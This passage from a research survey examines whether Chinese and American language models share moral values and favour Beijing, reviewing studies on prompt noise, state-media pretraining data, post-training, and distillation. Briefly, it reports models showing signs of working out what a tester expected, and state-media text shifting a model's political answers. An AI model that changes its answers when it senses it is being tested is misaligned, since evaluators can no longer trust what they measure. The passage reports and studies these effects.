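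DeepSeek's models were less uniform. DeepSeek R1 and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the scale from traditional to secular. On separate questions from a poll of American voters, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model, though being conservative by American standards isn't the same as answering like Chinese people. These differences show that a finding about one DeepSeek model may not hold for the next.

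### How reliable are the answers?

A model may give a different answer if someone rewords the instructions or asks again. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) measured this variation in twelve models, four of them Chinese, using ten questions of the kind behind The Economist's map. Each model was asked each question ten times with the same prompt and then with 30 versions of the instructions, some neutral, some friendly and some combative. The paper added the variation from repeating the prompt to the variation from rewording it, and compared the total with the spread between the models' average answers.

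The noise was larger than the differences between models in 49 of 117 cases. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Even questions that looked reliable overall could be unstable for a particular model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question on homosexuality, one of the questions behind the gap Haslett and colleagues found.

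Yet all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell on the self-expression side. (The other two refused too many questions.) The four Chinese models, Yi-6B and three versions of Qwen2.5, scored between 1.81 and 3.38 on that axis, further towards self-expression than Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 1.28. These four were small, older models, and the researchers asked only in English.

This much noise leaves the exact position of any one model uncertain, so it is unwise to rank individual models or read much into the 0.03 difference between Chinese and American models. It casts much less doubt on the 0.30 gap, which is ten times as large and points the same way in models from many companies, so the general lean is fairly well established for this kind of question.

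### Political questions about China

Haslett and colleagues left political regimes out of their 19 questions, partly because the World Values Survey has no answers from Chinese respondents to some questions on that subject. Because researchers can't compare models' answers about Chinese politics with what Chinese people think, they usually measure whether the answers favour Beijing.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, avoided questionnaires and gave models writing tasks, such as drafting a letter or outlining a report. The tasks covered 30 issues concerning China, taken from American news, and 30 concerning the United States, taken from Chinese news. Each of four models received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Another model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, classified each text as favourable, neutral or critical.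 These are the results for the China issues, adding together texts that were wholly or mostly on one side:

| Model | English: favourable | English: critical | Chinese: favourable | Chinese: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11.2% | 33.4% | 31.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 11.9% | 39.7% | 22.0% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16.1% | 34.1% | 38.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 12.8% | 27.1% | 39.0% | 10.8% |

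In English, both Chinese models wrote critically about China at least twice as often as they wrote favourably. In Chinese, they wrote favourably more often than critically, and GPT-4o-mini showed the same reversal. The Chinese models were the most favourable to China in both languages, though only by a small margin in English. About 30% of their Chinese texts on American issues were critical, compared with 19% of their English ones.

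Across the 60 issues, the prompt's language changed the mix of stances slightly more than the model's country of origin did (0.0663 versus 0.0559, where 0 means no difference). Language mattered most on Chinese issues such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while origin mattered more on many American issues.

This study, Haslett and colleagues' and Luther and Brown's all tested DeepSeek-V3. Its answers to moral and cultural questions are closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's, but when it writes in Chinese, it is favourable to China more than twice as often as it is critical. Testing it only on homosexuality and divorce would not reveal this favourable treatment of China.

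The pattern persists in models from 2026. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, published by the testing company Vals AI in October, Ozerov (2026) asked models including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max hundreds of politically sensitive questions. Chinese models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger than in American models. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. But when asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the main documented areas of abuse.

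Ozerov defines a "pro-China lean" broadly, to include agreeing with official positions, describing the Chinese government in ways a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, and siding with government authority in general. Siding with authority in general is closer to a value than to a position on China, so a high score could reflect either a model's values or its positions on China.

The results also depended on the setting. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally made its answers less pro-China, as did running Chinese models inside coding-agent software. Requiring a yes or no instead of a free answer changed the results, sometimes substantially, and more models showed signs of working out what the tester expected. This also matters for the moral surveys, because Haslett and colleagues had models reply with only a number.

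## Is English training data the cause?

English text may well contribute to the American lean in Chinese models' moral answers, but nobody seems to have run the experiment that would show it. The evidence on political answers about China is better, and it points mainly to post-training and the content of Chinese text.

### Four possible causes

Haslett and colleagues write that they "can only speculate" about why the models lean American. They suggest English text, distillation and post-training for harmlessness. The language of the prompt is a fourth candidate. Each would leave a different pattern:

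| Possible cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| English text in pretraining | The model absorbs views common in English writing | Base models already lean American, and lean less as the share of Chinese text rises |
| Post-training for helpfulness and harmlessness | Developers in both countries reward similar answers | Base models lean little and chat models lean a lot, especially on questions about harm |
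| Distillation from American models | Chinese developers train on answers from models like ChatGPT or Claude | Chinese models made without such answers lean less |
| Language of the prompt | A question in English draws on English text | The lean mostly disappears when the question is in Chinese |

The last prediction fails for moral questions, since most of the gap remained when Haslett and colleagues asked them in Chinese. The language of a question does change models' moral answers, but not in a way that obviously follows national cultures. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire across languages, the answers in Chinese were most like those in Spanish.

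Comparing finished models can't separate the effects of the other three causes. If Qwen leaned more American than GLM, the reason could be that Alibaba used more English text than Zhipu, different examples in post-training, or more output from American chatbots, and neither company publishes enough to tell. The models also differ in size and design. The causes overlap too, since a file of ChatGPT conversations used in post-training can be English text, harmlessness training and distillation at once. Because all twenty models in Haslett and colleagues' study leaned the same way, there is no unaffected model to compare them with.

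Nguyen and Ahmad tested AceGPT-7B, a model whose developers had given it extra training on Arabic text. If training data determined a model's values, AceGPT's answers should have moved towards those of Arab respondents, but they didn't. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean reflects the survey more than the training data. But AceGPT was built on Llama 2, a mostly English model from the American company Meta, so the Arabic text may have been too little to change its values. An English-only survey also can't explain a lean that appears in Chinese as well.

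### Adding Chinese text to an American model

The best evidence that pretraining text affects a model's answers is the 2026 *Nature* study that Pierson and Wang described, *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues. It concerns influence in the opposite direction, from Chinese text into American models.

The researchers first looked for state media in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They compared its Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.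 Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of this material.

They then tested what such text does. They took Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years
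- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, gave each copy the same post-training in English, and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama 2 model that had the same post-training but no extra Chinese text, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it picked the copy's answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese.

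The other two sets had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. All of these documents were in Chinese, so their language can't explain the difference, and it evidently mattered who wrote them and why.

The effect also survived post-training, as it must for the Chinese argument about English text to hold. But this post-training used general instructions and wasn't meant to change the model's politics. The model was also trained on the state media last, and text seen late in training probably has more influence. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1 but say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

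If scripted Chinese news can make an American model more favourable to Beijing, American newspapers could plausibly make a Chinese model more critical of it. The experiment didn't test that, and its questions were about Chinese politics, not divorce or corporal punishment. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts, in English as well as in Chinese. Differences in web text alone are unlikely to produce such a one-sided result, which suggests that training text is only part of the cause, even in politics.

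### Has anyone varied the language mix?

To test this directly, researchers would train several models that differ only in the shares of English and Chinese in their pretraining text, give them identical post-training, and ask them the survey questions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this.

*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The study trained 40 small models with the same design, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese. It then examined where 1,000 English concepts fell within each model on 50 contrasts, such as individualism versus collectivism. For example, "wedding dress" might be closer to white or to red.

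Two models trained on the same language differ a little by chance, so Mukherjee and colleagues used English-only models with different random starting points as a baseline. The second language shifted the English concepts by more than this baseline in all 32 comparisons, even when both models had seen the same amount of English. So the language mix can change how a model represents ideas in English. However, the shifts went in various directions. The researchers also measured only the models' internal representations, and they warn that the results don't show any change in what a model writes.

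*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the mix on a larger scale, from 25 to 400 languages, while holding the total amount of text constant. But its benchmarks measure skills such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, so the results don't show whether the mix affects a model's values.

Waight and colleagues would have preferred to train models from scratch on different mixtures of training data, but they call this prohibitively expensive. Very small models are cheaper to train but answer questionnaires poorly. Another difficulty is that English and Chinese texts differ in origin as well as language. A researcher could separate the two by training one model on American newspapers in English and another on the same newspapers translated into Chinese. If both models leaned equally American, that would support Wang and Zhi's claim that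 translated opinion keeps its original values, and replacing English text with translations would do little to change a model's values.

### Comparing base models with chat models

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it. Any difference between the two must come from post-training.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven pairs of models, four Chinese and three Western. They wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, one country's military aircraft enters the other's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names,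 and kept the 31 scenarios in which the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

They measured the preference in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The results for the Chinese models in English were:

| Model | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | -0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu AI) | -1.47 | -0.10 | +1.36 |
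| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | -0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | -0.47 | -0.72 | -0.25 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral on China, but its chat model favoured China by about 18 to 1. The chat model also favoured invented countries with Chinese-sounding names, rating "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. All three Western models moved against China in post-training. In total, six of the seven model families moved towards their maker's side.

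The general pattern is weaker than the Qwen result. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight. The six include GLM, but Bladon and Bent suspect its base model had already seen some post-training data, so they exclude it when they describe base models as neutral. The six also include Mistral, whose base model almost never chose either permitted answer, which makes its starting score unreliable. Yi moved the other way, and Baichuan's chat model was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Qwen is the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

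Even Qwen's score fell to +0.84, or a little over 2 to 1, when the model had to explain its reasoning before answering, so the result depends on the method. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A base model may also have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out, so post-training might reveal an existing bias as well as create a new one.

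Bladon and Bent also say that Alibaba pretrained Qwen "primarily" on Chinese text, and use this to argue against the idea that Chinese text makes a model pro-China. They cite no source, and Alibaba's Qwen3 report doesn't give language shares either. If Qwen's corpus was mostly English, its near-neutral base model would instead be evidence that English text doesn't make a model anti-China. The finding about post-training holds either way, but the study can't show how Chinese or English text affected the model.

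It also didn't test moral values. A larger version of Qwen 2.5 was among the models that answered Haslett and colleagues' moral questions more like Americans. So whatever in Alibaba's post-training made Qwen sympathetic to China probably didn't give it Chinese views on homosexuality or casual sex.

### Which part of post-training matters?

Other studies have followed models' opinions through post-training. For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, asking them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion as training went on. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, became more neutral on immigration, while those trained on Alpaca,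 a set of artificial tasks and answers, became more supportive of it. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

The next stage, training on rated answers, changed the models' views little, even with HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. Bhatia and colleagues found that the higher-rated and lower-rated answers in such datasets usually differ more in style than in opinion. When they made their own pairs of answers with opposing opinions, one common training method shifted the models' views considerably.

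Bhatia and colleagues' results complicate Haslett and colleagues' suggestion that harmlessness training makes Chinese models answer like Americans. The suggestion is reasonable, because the care statements behind part of the gap are largely about avoiding harm. But if the results carry over to those statements, the example answers a developer chooses may matter more than ratings for harmlessness. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test those statements or study pretraining.

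Post-training moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and chat models on conflicts between a cultural norm and a person's own preference. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to side with the person, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to side with the norm. If American-style post-training always taught individualism, DeepSeek should have shifted toward the person.

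There is some evidence that post-training has a more general effect. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite David Rozado, who found that most chat models leaned left on political tests while their base models were comparatively neutral. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) is more relevant to morality because it used World Values Survey questions. It compared a Llama base model with three successive stages of its post-training and, according to its subtitle, post-training erases differences between cultures. That could help explain why models from different countries answer alike, though models could lose cultural differences without becoming American.

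### Do values pass through distillation?

Chinese developers have trained on American models' outputs (distillation) on a large scale, according to the American companies and agencies that object to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's newer name), dates the activity to at least late 2024, and describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Neither disclosure measures how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes.

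The companies wanted abilities such as reasoning, not opinions. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that opinions can be passed on along with abilities. They first trained pairs of Llama models to express the views of opposing groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each of these teacher models then answered 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or mathematics, and the researchers trained smaller student models on the answers.

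The students saw no questions about opinions during this training, but students of opposing teachers still came to disagree in the same direction as their teachers. This happened for every subject and every student model, including students from a different model family. The effect was weakest in Qwen3-1.7B, the only Chinese student model.

A Chinese model might therefore pick up American values from answers to mathematics problems. How much is unclear, because Liu and colleagues deliberately gave the teacher models strong views and used small student models. A Chinese developer would also post-train the model further, and Liu and colleagues found that another round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples could remove a model's existing preference.

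Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. That suggests distillation doesn't pass on all learned behaviour, though a safeguard is different from an opinion about divorce, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous.

The timing counts against distillation as the main explanation. The twenty models that Haslett and colleagues tested included Baichuan2-13B-Chat and Yi-34B-Chat, which already leaned American. Both were released in 2023, before the campaigns that the US agencies describe. Their developers could have used ChatGPT's answers earlier, on a smaller scale or through public datasets, so this doesn't rule distillation out. But distillation can only pass on a lean that the American models already had. Those models could have acquired it from English text,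 their own post-training or both. Comparing how their base and chat versions answer the same moral questions would be a simple first test.
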